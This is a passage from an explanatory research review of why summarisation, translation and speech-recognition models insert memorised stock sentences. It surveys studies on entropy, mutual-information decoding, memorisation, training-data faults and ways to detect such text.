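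This is the best evidence so far that pretraining contributes to the kind of hallucinations that Salkar and colleagues studied in summaries, but it is a correlation across 15 countries and covers only one kind of error. Cao and colleagues, by contrast, traced many of the correct details that BART added to summaries back to its fine-tuning data, XSum, so pretraining and fine-tuning may supply different kinds of content.

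Such associations could also explain how BART changed "African" to "African-American" in its version of the letters opening, even if no page in the corpus contains the altered wording. Similarly, BART's association of Naoki Tsukahara's name with Japan came from pretraining, but a search for the sentence about him would probably find no page that says his mother is French.

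## Why does the model fall back on stored text?

A model uses a stock sentence in a summary only when that sentence is more probable than sentences about the document. The usual explanation is that when the document gives little guidance, the most probable words are those that are common whatever the document says, and that once the model starts a memorised sentence, each word makes the next one nearly certain.

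### How a formula wins

Suppose that a summariser is choosing between "In our series of letters from African journalists" and an eight-word opening about the document itself. These are invented probabilities for a vague document and a clear one:

| Document | Opening | First word | Each of the next seven words | All eight words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Formula | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.056 |
| Vague | About the document | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.0004 |
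| Clear | Formula | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.0009 |
| Clear | About the document | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.033 |

With the vague document, the formula's first word is only slightly more probable than the other opening's, but the formula's probability barely falls after that, since 0.06 × 0.99⁷ is about 0.056. The other opening has several plausible continuations at every step, so its probability halves each time and ends up about 140 times lower than the formula's. With the clear document, the opening about the document is 35 times more probable than the formula. A real formula takes longer to become predictable, because "In our" could begin many sentences, but few alternatives are left after "series of letters".

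Beam search keeps several partial summaries at once, so it can produce the formula even if the formula's first word isn't the most probable one. If that word had a probability of only 0.01 in the vague case, a system that always took the most probable next word would never start the formula. Beam search would keep it as long as it was among the five most probable partial summaries, and by the fourth word it would be the most probable (0.0097 against 0.0063).

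Searching for the most probable summary can also make a rare string common. Suppose 1% of the training summaries for a certain kind of document begin with the same formula, and no two of the other 99% begin alike. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly gives the formula a probability of 0.01 and every other opening much less. Picking openings at random according to these probabilities would produce the formula in one summary out of a hundred, while searching for the most probable opening produces it every time. This may be why "this paper reports the results of an investigation" was over a thousand times more frequent in BART's news summaries than in its fine-tuning documents.

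### Where summarisers are uncertain

Researchers usually measure a model's uncertainty about the next token by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$$

Entropy is near zero when one token has nearly all the probability, and it is 4.6 when 100 tokens are equally likely.

*Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty* (Xu, Desai and Durrett, 2020) measured entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, while BART and PEGASUS wrote summaries. For both models, entropy was highest at the start of a sentence and lowest at the end. On CNN/DailyMail, it fell below 2 after the first fifth of a sentence, because the models had usually found a passage to copy by then. On XSum, it stayed fairly level until the last fifth. BART had much higher entropy than PEGASUS at the start of a sentence, which may partly explain why BART repeats itself more.

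Copying was the main source of certainty. When a model wrote two words that also stood together in the article, the median entropy was 0.95 on CNN/DailyMail and 1.20 on XSum. For new word pairs, it was 2.27 and 1.75. When a model was most certain, its attention was concentrated on a few words of the article, including the one it was about to write. A memorised formula could also make a model certain, even with nothing in the article to copy. PEGASUS wrote many new word pairs with an entropy below 1, especially on XSum, but Xu and colleagues don't separate formulas from ordinary phrases.

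They also found that entropy tends to rise where one phrase ends and another begins, because the sentence could continue in several ways there. Inside a phrase such as "16 felony counts", it was below 0.1. A formula also fixes what comes after these boundaries, so the document has less influence at the points where it would normally have the most.

The most direct evidence on hallucination comes from van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. They used the 500 XSum reference summaries in which annotators had marked every unsupported word for Maynez and colleagues. They ran these summaries through BART and through TranS2S, a summariser without pretraining, and recorded how uncertain each model was at every token and what log-probability it gave to the journalist's choice:

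| Token in the reference summary | BART: entropy | BART: log-probability | TranS2S: entropy | TranS2S: log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 2.39 | −2.15 | 3.69 | −3.58 |
| First in an unsupported run | 3.11 | −3.48 | 4.20 | −5.62 |
| Later in an unsupported run | 2.45 | −2.35 | 3.74 | −5.01 |

(The paper's appendix labels some of the entropies differently from its main text. The table follows the main text, which fits the log-probabilities better.)

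At the start of an unsupported run, BART's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 22 equally likely tokens, compared with 11 for supported text. After the first token, the uncertainty drops almost to the normal level. The explanation predicts this pattern, but the later tokens have probabilities far below 0.99, presumably because most of these runs are individual facts rather than formulaic text.

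But journalists wrote all of these words, and a model ought to be uncertain when a journalist adds a fact that the article lacks, because nothing in the article predicts it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model's own hallucinations begin at uncertain steps. *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021) links hallucination to uncertainty in two other tasks, describing images and turning data into text, and reports that penalising uncertain choices reduced hallucination. The obvious test would be to measure the entropy at the first word of the strings that Salkar and colleagues found, but apparently nobody has done this.

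### Subtracting what is probable anyway

If uncertain models favour words that are probable without the document, a system could correct for this while it writes. The rule that van der Poel and colleagues propose leaves the score of a candidate token $y$ unchanged when entropy is below a threshold $\tau$. At or above the threshold, it becomes

$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid y_{<t}, D) - \lambda \log p(y \mid y_{<t})$$

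where $D$ is the source document and $y_{<t}$ stands for the words written so far. The first probability comes from the summariser. The second comes from a separate language model that never sees the document, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. With $\lambda = 1$, the score is the pointwise mutual information of the token and the document, which measures how much more probable the document makes the token.

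The best settings for BART were $\lambda = 0.656$ and $\tau = 3.60$. Here is the rule at work on invented probabilities for the first word of a football summary, at a step where entropy is above the threshold:

| Candidate | Probability with the document | Probability without it | Ordinary score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In" (starts the formula) | 0.06 | 0.08 | −2.81 | −1.16 |
| "Barcelona" | 0.04 | 0.0005 | −3.22 | 1.77 |
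| A rare, unsuitable word | 0.001 | 0.000001 | −6.91 | 2.16 |

The ordinary score ranks "In" highest. The adjusted score ranks "Barcelona" above "In" because the document made "Barcelona" 80 times more probable. But it ranks the unsuitable word highest, because that word was so improbable to begin with. This is a good reason to apply the rule sparingly. Applying the rule at every step lowered ROUGE-L, a version of the ROUGE score, by 3.13%, compared with about 1% when it was applied only at uncertain steps.

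The benefits were small. BART's ROUGE-L score stayed at 0.372. One automatic measure of factuality rose from 0.126 to 0.128, while another fell from 0.232 to 0.227. For TranS2S, the first rose from 0.155 to 0.167 and the second fell from 0.221 to 0.193. The researchers trust the first measure more because its detector was trained on XSum, but they did not ask people to rate the summaries.

They also rescored the 500 annotated summaries. For BART, the score of the first token in an unsupported run fell by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.07 for supported tokens. (The rule as printed can only raise a score, so they presumably rescaled the results.) They had chosen $\lambda$ and $\tau$ partly to lower the scores of those same first tokens, so this comparison is biased in the method's favor.

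In their example, the rule helped one model and hurt the other. The article reports that a driver who had been drinking killed a motorcyclist. With the rule, BART's "A man has been jailed" became "A drink-driver has been jailed", which is more informative. TranS2S had written that the driver caused "the death of a man", but with the rule it wrote that he crashed into "a car which killed a couple".

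The rule has to act early to prevent a stock sentence, because by the time the summariser has written "In our series of letters from African", entropy is close to zero and the rule is off. The rule also depends on the second model's training data. The researchers trained theirs only on XSum's articles and summaries, so it would assign the letters formula a high probability. It would assign a low probability to a formula that BART had learned only in pretraining, and the rule could then favour that formula.

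The text a model falls back on may also depend on the topic. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024) suggest that a document's subject triggers text that is common for that subject, at the expense of the document's details. They therefore compare each token's probability given the document with its probability within the domain. This fits the transfer-news line better than a general fallback does, because PEGASUS added the line to a story about a football transfer. It can't explain why a model summarizing a post about business-writing classes wrote about a columnist at the University of Cape Town.

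### Memorised translations

Machine translation systems have the same encoder-decoder design as abstractive summarisers. The translation models in the next two studies had no separate pretraining, so anything they memorised came from their translated sentence pairs.

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, first measured how far a model had memorised each pair. They trained ten German-to-English models, each on a random 101,000 of 160,000 pairs. The memorisation value of pair $i$ is

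$$\text{mem}(i) = \overline{M}_{\text{with } i} - \overline{M}_{\text{without } i}$$

where $M$ is the overlap between a model's translation and the one in the training data, averaged over the models trained with the pair and those trained without it. A high value means that models get the translation right only if they have seen it. "Gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble" scored 0.94.

They then put one common word in front of each source sentence, trying 30 different words. They counted a hallucination if the original translation had been acceptable and the new one had almost nothing in common with it. This happened to 51 of the 100 most memorised sentences and 1 of 100 random ones. The gap shrank to 42 against 2 with another measure of shared wording, and to 8 against 4 when only a perfect match counted.

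This shows that memorised pairs are fragile, but the new output need not be memorised text. A second experiment is closer to the problem of stock sentences. The researchers added 21,000 wrong pairs to the training data in different patterns, and tested each model on 21 source sentences:

| Wrong pairs added to the training data | Unrelated translations of the 21 sentences | Exact copies of a training translation |
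|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 21,000 different sources, each with a different translation | 7 | 0 |
| 21,000 different sources sharing 21 translations | 9 | 8 |

In the last row, the same text is attached to many unrelated sources, as with boilerplate. None of the 21 test sentences was in the training data, but the model produced one of the repeated translations for eight of them. For example, it translated a German sentence about an unpleasant situation as a football player's remarks on a victory. Each repeated translation made up about 0.55% of the training pairs, which is close to the highest estimate for the letters formula in XSum. From English to German, the same pattern produced only two copies, so the effect varies a good deal.

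When 21 whole pairs with wrong translations were instead repeated 1,000 times each, the model learned them perfectly but seldom used those translations for other sources. The researchers had each model retranslate the original training sentences and counted the poor translations that several different sources shared. There were 135 for this model, 120 for the model without added errors, and 688 for the one trained on translations that were each paired with many different sources. Training on one output paired with many different inputs seems to teach the decoder to produce that output whatever the input is.

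The ordinary test score fell only from 33.65 to 33.26 with the shared translations. The test sentences that triggered the copies were more like the sources of the wrong pairs than like ordinary test sentences. A model can therefore learn to give a stock output for a particular kind of input and still perform well on average.

### Output from too little input

A year later, Raunak and Menezes (2022), in *Finding Memo*, introduced a test that takes less compute because it needs only one model. They count a translation as extractively memorised if the model reproduces it exactly as it appears in the training data when given at most the first 75% of the source sentence. They trained an English-to-German model on 48.2 million pairs and tested 208,242 of them. The model had memorised 520, or 0.25%.

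In one training pair, the source is "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses", but the German translation leaves out the courses. The model still left them out when the researchers changed "Spanish" to "University" or "Summer". When they changed "Why" to "You", it translated the whole text.

The same thing happened across the memorised pairs. Changing a word near the end of the source left the memorised translation intact in 52% of cases, compared with 17% for earlier words and 8% for the first word. The beginning of the sentence apparently triggers the memorised output, and the rest has little effect. When the researchers put an exclamation mark in front of the source, they got a new translation for 339 of the 520 pairs, and these were much better on average. So the model could often translate the sentence properly but produced the memorised translation instead.

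Commercial systems did this too. In October 2022, Google Translate rendered "Madam President, Commissioner, ladies and doctors" using the German for "ladies and gentlemen". The opening of the stock phrase influenced the translation more than the word "doctors" did.

Repetition made memorisation more likely. The model had memorised 0.17% of the pairs that occurred once, 0.32% of those that occurred twice and 0.72% of those that occurred five times, though the last figure is based on seven pairs. This agrees with research on language models. *FictionalQA* describes the effect of repetition as the most widely corroborated finding about memorisation. Larger models need fewer repetitions. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that repeated data is also becoming harder to avoid in pretraining.

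Memorised text can pass from one model to another. Developers often train a small translation model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) compared such students with models of the same size trained on the original translations. The students' rate of extractive memorisation was 57% higher, although their training data contained only about 18% of the original translations. They also gave the same translation to five or more different sources about 14% more often.

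One student model received the words "Electrical industry in Dominican" and added "AmarillasLatinas.net" to its translation. The full training sentence ended with this website's name, but the part the student received did not include it. This closely resembles the transfer-news line, except that the student had learned the name from its teacher's output. The teacher did not add the name when it received the same words.

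Translation and summarising differ in ways that limit the comparison:

- A translation should cover the whole source, so an exact translation from part of it is suspicious. A good summary of a news article may need only the first few sentences, so the 75% test would wrongly flag many summaries.
- In *Finding Memo*, the trigger is in the source. In a summary it may be in the summary's own first words, as with "In our series of letters".
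- These models can show how fallback works, but they can't show whether a summariser's text came from pretraining or fine-tuning.

Training may also make it hard for a decoder to abandon a bad start. During training, the preceding words always come from a correct output, so the model gets no practice at recovering from a bad one. van der Poel and colleagues note that earlier researchers proposed this as a cause of hallucination in translation, but that the evidence is tentative.

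### Reference summaries that go beyond the article

The model falls back on stored text only if it has learned that a summary may contain unsupported text, and it learns this from reference summaries. When a reference contains something that can't be predicted from the article, the model can reduce its error only by learning what such summaries usually contain. Maynez and colleagues similarly argue that the decoder behaves more like an open-ended language model if the document informs it poorly and training ignores mismatches between articles and references.

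Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, tested this cause by changing the training data. They fine-tuned BART on *New York Times* articles and counted the summaries that named a person who was absent from the article. They then removed some of the training examples and fine-tuned it again:

| Training examples removed | Summaries with an unsupported person | ROUGE-L |
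|---|---|---|
| None | 18.05% | 44.54 |
| 23,000 whose references named an unsupported person | 7.14% | 44.94 |
| 50,000 chosen by the researchers' own method | 5.24% | 42.51 |
| 50,000 chosen by an older method, TracIn | 17.86% | 41.16 |

Removing the faulty examples cut the errors by 60% without lowering the summaries' ROUGE score. The control in the last row shows that simply training on fewer examples doesn't help. For their own method, the researchers corrected just 20 bad summaries by hand, then looked for training examples that made the bad versions more probable than the corrected ones.

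This is the strongest evidence that unsupported references cause unsupported output. But 7% of the summaries still named an unsupported person. The software that finds names may have missed some faulty references, or BART may have supplied the names from pretraining. The experiment covers only names of people. The same software also both selected the 23,000 examples and scored the results, which probably makes the improvement look a little larger than it is.

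In a second experiment, the researchers planted errors in XSum's references by changing "England" to "China" in 2,383 of them, about 1.2% of the training set, while leaving "England" in the articles. After training on this data, BART made the same substitution in some summaries of new articles. The researchers don't report how often this happened, but errors in that small share of references were evidently enough to cause it.

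The stray link lines in CNN/DailyMail are faults of this kind. Kryściński and colleagues counted flaws in the dataset's training summaries, including such links. These flaws are less than half as common as the England substitution. A link line is easier to learn than an arbitrary name because its wording barely changes between articles.

### How newer models weigh memory against input

A model's task is harder when its input contradicts what it has stored. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 language models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. They used 47,299 such prompts about capitals and smaller sets about authors, athletes, companies and languages.

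Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on memory. This is partly because small models had memorised less. The smaller Pythia models could not say who wrote any of the books even without a false statement in the input, so they seemed to follow the input only because they had no memorised answer to give. Most models also relied more on memory for countries that people write about often, but the largest model tested, Qwen3-32B, did not show this effect.

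Rewording the question changed the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. In one Pythia model, putting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the input from 29% to 93%, but in some other model families unrelated text had the opposite effect. Further training after pretraining had no consistent effect. It made the Qwen3 models rely less on memory and the Ministral models trained to follow instructions rely more on it.

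Only one change shifted all 31 models in the same direction. They followed the input more often when the researchers replaced the single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens supporting it. This fits the idea that models fall back on memory when the input guides them weakly. But for these prompts, the models had a stored answer that conflicted with the input, whereas a stray advertisement answers no question and contradicts nothing in the article.

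A document's length can also weaken its influence on the summary. *End-to-End Long Document Summarization using Gradient Caching* (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o to summarise films and books, once from the full text and once from only the title and year. Both models did worse with the full text, and the paper infers that they probably relied on memorised content and handled very long input poorly. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) tested newer models that accept much longer input and found that the full text gave better summaries for most books.

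## Do general-purpose language models do this when they summarise?

There seems to be no published count of long stock sentences in summaries by current models, so their frequency is unknown. The rates that Salkar and colleagues measured don't apply to these models, because they fine-tuned each system on a single dataset. That fine-tuning alone explains the letters opening and probably the transfer-news line. A general-purpose model learns to follow instructions from examples of many tasks, so one newspaper's formula should have much less influence on its summaries. But general-purpose models have also stored far more text than BART did, as Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues showed when they recovered long passages of novels from three of them.

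Researchers have measured unsupported facts in these models' summaries, such as a date that the document doesn't give. Shaib and colleagues measured repeated sentence patterns. Neither measure shows how often a model adds a stock sentence, because a model can get a date wrong without reciting anything, and a sentence with a familiar pattern can be accurate.

### Unsupported facts

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, tested 14 instruction-following models on nine tasks, two of which supply a text to work from. The models summarised 1,278 CNN/DailyMail articles and simplified 1,000 passages from WikiLarge, a dataset based on Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 then split each output into separate facts and judged whether the source supported each one. These are the average shares of unsupported facts for half of the models:

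| Model | Summarising | Simplifying |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-4 | 3% | 5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 2% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 6% | 10% |
| OLMo 7B | 9% | 14% |
| RedPajama 7B | 46% | 47% |
| Alpaca 7B | 70% | 31% |

The researchers reviewed 100 of the checker's judgements for each task by hand and agreed with 91% for summaries and 92% for simplified passages. The checker's error rate is therefore higher than the best models' scores, so a difference between 2% and 3% means very little. GPT-3.5 also graded its own summaries.

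This method could easily miss the transfer-news line, because GPT-3.5 had to break each summary into "independent facts" and the line states none.

Ravichander and colleagues also tried to trace the errors to pretraining data. They call an error type A if the data contained the correct fact, type B if it contained the false statement or one that the model took out of context, and type C if it contained neither. A memorised newspaper introduction in a summary of something else would be type B. Their clearest type B errors are in computer code, where models imported software packages that don't exist. Of 73 package names that OLMo invented, 28 occur in its pretraining data. Some of the names that models invented belong to files inside somebody's project, so they work only there.

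They found no such link for summaries. They read 100 unsupported statements from the better models and judged that 83 misused something in the article and 17 added something from outside. OLMo wrote 11 of those 17. Of a further 50 errors by OLMo, 23 added outside material, and about 20 of these stated a traceable fact. For each fact, the researchers read ten relevant documents from OLMo's pretraining data, and they found no support for any of the facts. Ten documents are a tiny part of the corpus, so it may still contain the facts, but the result gives no reason to think that the model was reciting.

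The result for simplification was different. Ravichander and colleagues could check the hallucinated term in 49 samples, and 65.3% of those terms occurred in pretraining data. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because a term is much shorter than a sentence and a large web corpus contains most ordinary terms, whether or not the model learned to misuse them there. It is more surprising that about a third of the terms were missing.

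These models are now old, but newer ones still add unsupported material. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and those who pay for treatment. Across the 1,800 summaries, unsupported claims were the main failure of all three models.

The prompt can greatly reduce unsupported claims. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) covers question answering, in which models received reference material that answered only part of each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 140 of the 196 parts that the material didn't cover (71%), and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 161 of 178 (90%). Adding one sentence that told the models to stay within the material cut these rates to zero and 6% respectively. Users of BART and PEGASUS couldn't add such an instruction because those models didn't take any.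 Users of current models can, but may not if they just ask for a summary.

### Web text in ordinary answers

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), Aerni, Rando and colleagues measured how much of a chatbot's everyday output already exists on the web. They gave 3,696 ordinary prompts, such as requests for a tutorial or a travel blog post, to versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini, then searched ten terabytes of web text for exact matches of at least 50 characters. Such matches made up about 7% of Gemini's output and over 15% of Claude 3 Opus's. The median share was zero for human-written short stories, explanations and film reviews.

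Many of the matches were idioms, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Long matches were rare. About 2.5% of outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and 0.01% contained one of 1,000. The longest matches included 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes. News stories about events in the models' training data overlapped with the web almost twice as much as stories about later events, which shows that memory plays a part.

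None of the 15 tasks was summarising. Aerni and colleagues also analysed about 73,000 real conversations and found similar rates. Some of those users had probably asked for summaries, but the results don't list those conversations separately. The researchers' method would suit summaries because it already discounts text that the output shares with the prompt, which would contain the source document. The remaining matches would be web text that is absent from the source. The minimum match length would have to be lower, though, since "click here for all the latest transfer news" has only 43 characters.

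Aerni and colleagues didn't know what the models had read, so they used the public web as a substitute. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, used three models whose developers have published the pretraining data, and searched all of it. They counted outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens, which is three or four times as long as Aerni's minimum. The ranges cover four pairings of a model with a corpus:

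| What the model received | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A new sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

The 41.4% figure is for OLMo 3 32B. DFM Decoder, a model trained further on Danish, has the lowest figure in that row. Without a prompt it mostly wrote Danish, so its output rarely matched the English corpus.

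When the models were given no prompt, their long matches were mostly boilerplate. Comma, the model from which DFM Decoder was developed, wrote licences and code, OLMo 3 wrote coding exercises, and DFM Decoder wrote formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers. A prompt could also lead a model to write boilerplate from the prompt's genre. For example, an academic sentence led to an open-access licence notice, much as PEGASUS added a link for transfer news to a story about a transfer.

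The three models had learned only to continue text, and Barmina and colleagues warn against applying the results to models also trained to follow instructions. *Mimir* (2026) reports a similar test of a small model, in which 1,000 ordinary prompts produced only two matches of 50 tokens or more, so the rate also varies a good deal between models.

Instruction training may reduce recitation. *ParaPO* (2025) reports how much creative writing by Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, overlapped with existing text, measured in runs of 11 words. The overlap was 16.8 after the first stage of instruction training and 8.7 in the finished model. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), researchers gave GPT models the titles and abstracts of published papers and had them write the rest. Outside the abstract, the generated papers shared almost no 13-word runs with the originals.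 The longest shared runs were entries from standard reference lists, a kind of boilerplate. But the researchers compared each generated paper only with its original and one other paper, so they would have missed text from anywhere else.

*Attention Flows* (2026) may be the closest test on summaries. Nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarised whole novels, and their summaries overlapped only marginally with Wikipedia's. This is mildly reassuring, since a Wikipedia plot summary is an obvious thing for a model to have memorised. It doesn't rule out stray advertisements or disclaimers, because Wikipedia's plot summaries wouldn't contain them.

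### Summaries of missing text

If models fall back on stored text when the input gives them little guidance, they should be most likely to do so when a document is missing. *Beyond Facts* (2025) describes how models asked to analyse several articles, one of which was missing, sometimes invented the missing article. When models were asked to judge how well a response used an article to answer a question, but part of the material was missing, they often judged how well the response summarised the article instead.

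*From Single to Multi* (2024) tested a milder version with 250 sets of documents. The researchers asked models to summarise what each set contained on a related subtopic that none of its documents discussed. They told the models to write "No insights found" in such cases, but the models still wrote summaries, and did so more often as the number of documents grew.

Newer Claude models are less likely to invent missing input. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside account of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 500 prompts that referred to a missing attachment or contained an unfilled placeholder. Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing content in 93.8% of them, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model. It failed on about 31 prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, reports that the model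 is less likely to hallucinate inputs than earlier models.

These rates don't distinguish recited text from new text. If a model invents a plausible summary of a missing sales report, the whole summary is a hallucination, but it may not contain a single memorised sentence.

### Stock phrases over silence

Researchers have counted stock phrases in the output of Whisper, a speech-recognition system that OpenAI released in 2022. Like BART, it has an encoder and a decoder, but its encoder processes sound. The correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty, so any words Whisper writes for such a recording are a hallucination.

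Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran one version, large-v3, on 301,317 clips of noise, silence and everyday sounds. It wrote words for 40.3% of them. There were 41,231 different outputs, but the 1,270 that occurred more than once made up two-thirds of the total. These are some of them, as the researchers print them, without punctuation:

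| Output | Share of all hallucinations |
|---|---|
| "thank you" | 24.76% |
| "thanks for watching" | 10.32% |
| "thank you for watching" | 2.58% |
| "i m not sure what i m doing here" | 0.54% |
| "subtitles by the amara org community" | 0.46% |
| "hello everyone welcome to my channel" | 0.02% |

The subtitle credit alone appeared in roughly 560 clips. Barański and colleagues attribute such phrases to Whisper's training on video transcriptions. They infer this from the wording and don't report searching the training data, but a credit to Amara, a subtitling community, is hard to explain otherwise.

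Two of their other results fit the explanation that weak input leads to stored text. When they added silence to recordings of speech, 67.5% of the hallucinations they detected contained a phrase from their list of common ones. When they added noise instead, only 21.6% did, and most of the rest were loops in which Whisper repeated itself. Beam search also made the stock phrases more common. When the noise came before or after the speech, these phrases appeared in about 5% of transcripts with a beam of one and about 15% with a beam of five. One would expect this if searching for more probable text favours such phrases.

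In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) also attributes these phrases to weak input. Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 89.9% of 1,168 recordings of non-speech sounds. This is more than twice the earlier rate, probably because the recordings and settings differed.

Zolkepli also merged existing lists of Whisper's hallucinations into a single list of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. For 4,421 clips without speech, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase on the list, compared with roughly 18% to 22% for clips with speech. The 53.6% may be somewhat inflated because Whisper may have transcribed some of the same recordings twice. Three-quarters of the list comes from the clips that Barański and colleagues tested, and both studies drew on AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips.

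Stock phrases can also appear in a transcript after real speech. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) reports invented sentences in four of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. One of them ended with a subtitle credit, "Untertitel von" and a name, much as PEGASUS ended a football summary with a link line.

Whisper's errors are little evidence about pretraining, however, because OpenAI trained it directly on recordings paired with transcripts, with no earlier stage of general text that could have supplied the phrases. People rarely read subtitle credits aloud, so Whisper must have learned them from transcripts containing words that were not in the recordings. The link lines in CNN/DailyMail's reference summaries are the same kind of fault in fine-tuning data.

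Zolkepli's search for failures also suggests where to look for stock sentences in current summaries. Large-v3 failed on 54.7% of the clips from AudioSet but only 0.41% of those from GigaSpeech. GigaSpeech also contains YouTube audio, but only the parts with speech. Tests of summarising mostly use complete, readable articles, which are like GigaSpeech in that the unusable material has already been removed. Failed scans, empty files and web pages containing only a cookie notice would be a much better test.

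## How can such text be detected?

Apparently nobody has built a detector for stray stock sentences, but several tools made for other purposes should catch some of them. Each tool compares the summary with the source document, the system's other summaries, the model's own predictions or the training corpus, and which sentences it misses depends largely on which of these it uses.

### The source document

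The simplest test is to look for a long run of words that the source lacks. In *Newsroom*, Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) give a procedure for finding the runs that a summary does share with its article. They used it to describe their dataset of 1.3 million news summaries, not to detect errors. The program starts at the summary's first word and looks for the longest run from there that also occurs in the article. If it finds one, it marks the run as copied and jumps to the word after it. Otherwise, it marks the word as new and moves to the next one.

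Coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in copied runs. Density is the average length of the run that each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f} |f| \qquad\qquad \text{Density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f} |f|^2$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of words in the summary and $|f|$ is the length of a copied run $f$. A ten-word summary with copied runs of three and four words has a coverage of 0.7 and a density of (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5.

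The Farai Sevenzo summary has 22 words. Salkar and colleagues don't print the article that BART was summarising, so suppose that it contains the last eight words as one run, and "in", "of", "from" and "and" in other places:

| Words of the summary, in order | In the article? | Added to the coverage sum | Added to the density sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| In | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| our series | No | 0 | 0 |
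| of | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| letters | No | 0 | 0 |
| from | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| African-American journalists, film-maker | No | 0 | 0 |
| and | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| columnist Farai Sevenzo considers | No | 0 | 0 |
| the lessons learned from the 2013 Boston bombings | Yes | 8 | 64 |
| Total | | 12 | 68 |

Coverage is 12/22, or 0.55, and density is 68/22, or 3.1. The longest novel span is four words, because the stock opening is broken up by "in", "of", "from" and "and", which match words in almost any article. If the program ignores matches shorter than three words, the longest novel span grows to the full 14 words of the opening. Coverage then falls to 0.36, while density hardly changes (2.9).

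But a good paraphrase can look worse. Suppose the same article supports the sentence "Police chiefs say the attack on the marathon changed how they protect large crowds at public events" but shares no three-word run with it. The novel span is then all 17 words, and coverage is zero. Real summaries are often like this. An average XSum reference summary has 21 words, and about 17 of its 18 four-word runs are absent from the article. A detector that flagged long novel spans would flag nearly all of these summaries, which BBC journalists wrote.

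The test works better on systems that mostly copy. Suppose a 50-word football summary consists of three copied runs of 14 words, followed by the eight-word transfer-news line. Its coverage is 0.84 and its density is 11.8, so it looks faithful and heavily copied by both averages, but its longest novel span is the transfer-news line.

Flagging novel text gives many false alarms, even among the sentences that differ most from the source. In *Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products* (2022), Marfurt and Henderson ranked the sentences in BART's CNN/DailyMail summaries in two ways, by how many of their words were missing from the article and by how many separate pieces of the article they joined together. Human annotators checked the top 75 from each list and found hallucinations in 78 of the 150 sentences, while the other 72 were faithful.

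### The system's other summaries

Another test looks for long strings that recur in summaries of unrelated documents. It needs only the summaries, and Salkar and colleagues found their examples this way. Their repetition score counts runs of four words, which are too short for screening because 60% of the human XSum summaries share such a run with another summary. A practical screen would look for longer strings, drop those that also appear in the source of the summary, and compare how often the rest occur in machine summaries with how often people write them.

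The screen needs a large batch. These are the batch sizes that give a 95% chance of seeing each of the four published strings at least twice, assuming that they turn up independently at the rates that Salkar and colleagues found:

| String | Share of summaries | Batch needed |
|---|---|---|
| "however, there is insufficient evidence to" | 16.9% | about 27 |
| "this paper reports the results of an investigation" | 1.2% | about 380 |
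| "click here for all the latest transfer news" | 0.6% | about 750 |
| The letters opening with Farai Sevenzo | 0.1% | about 3,400 |

A company that runs a summarising service could easily collect this many summaries, but a person with only one can't use this method. The method also misses any passage that the model reproduces only once, however long. A changed name interferes less with detection, because the words around it still recur. For example, PEGASUS introduced both GustavoM and Ahmedou Ould-Abdallah with the same eleven words.

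A string that recurs across summaries isn't necessarily wrong. For example, "insufficient evidence" is the correct conclusion for many medical questions, so someone still has to compare each flagged summary with its source.

### The model's own signals

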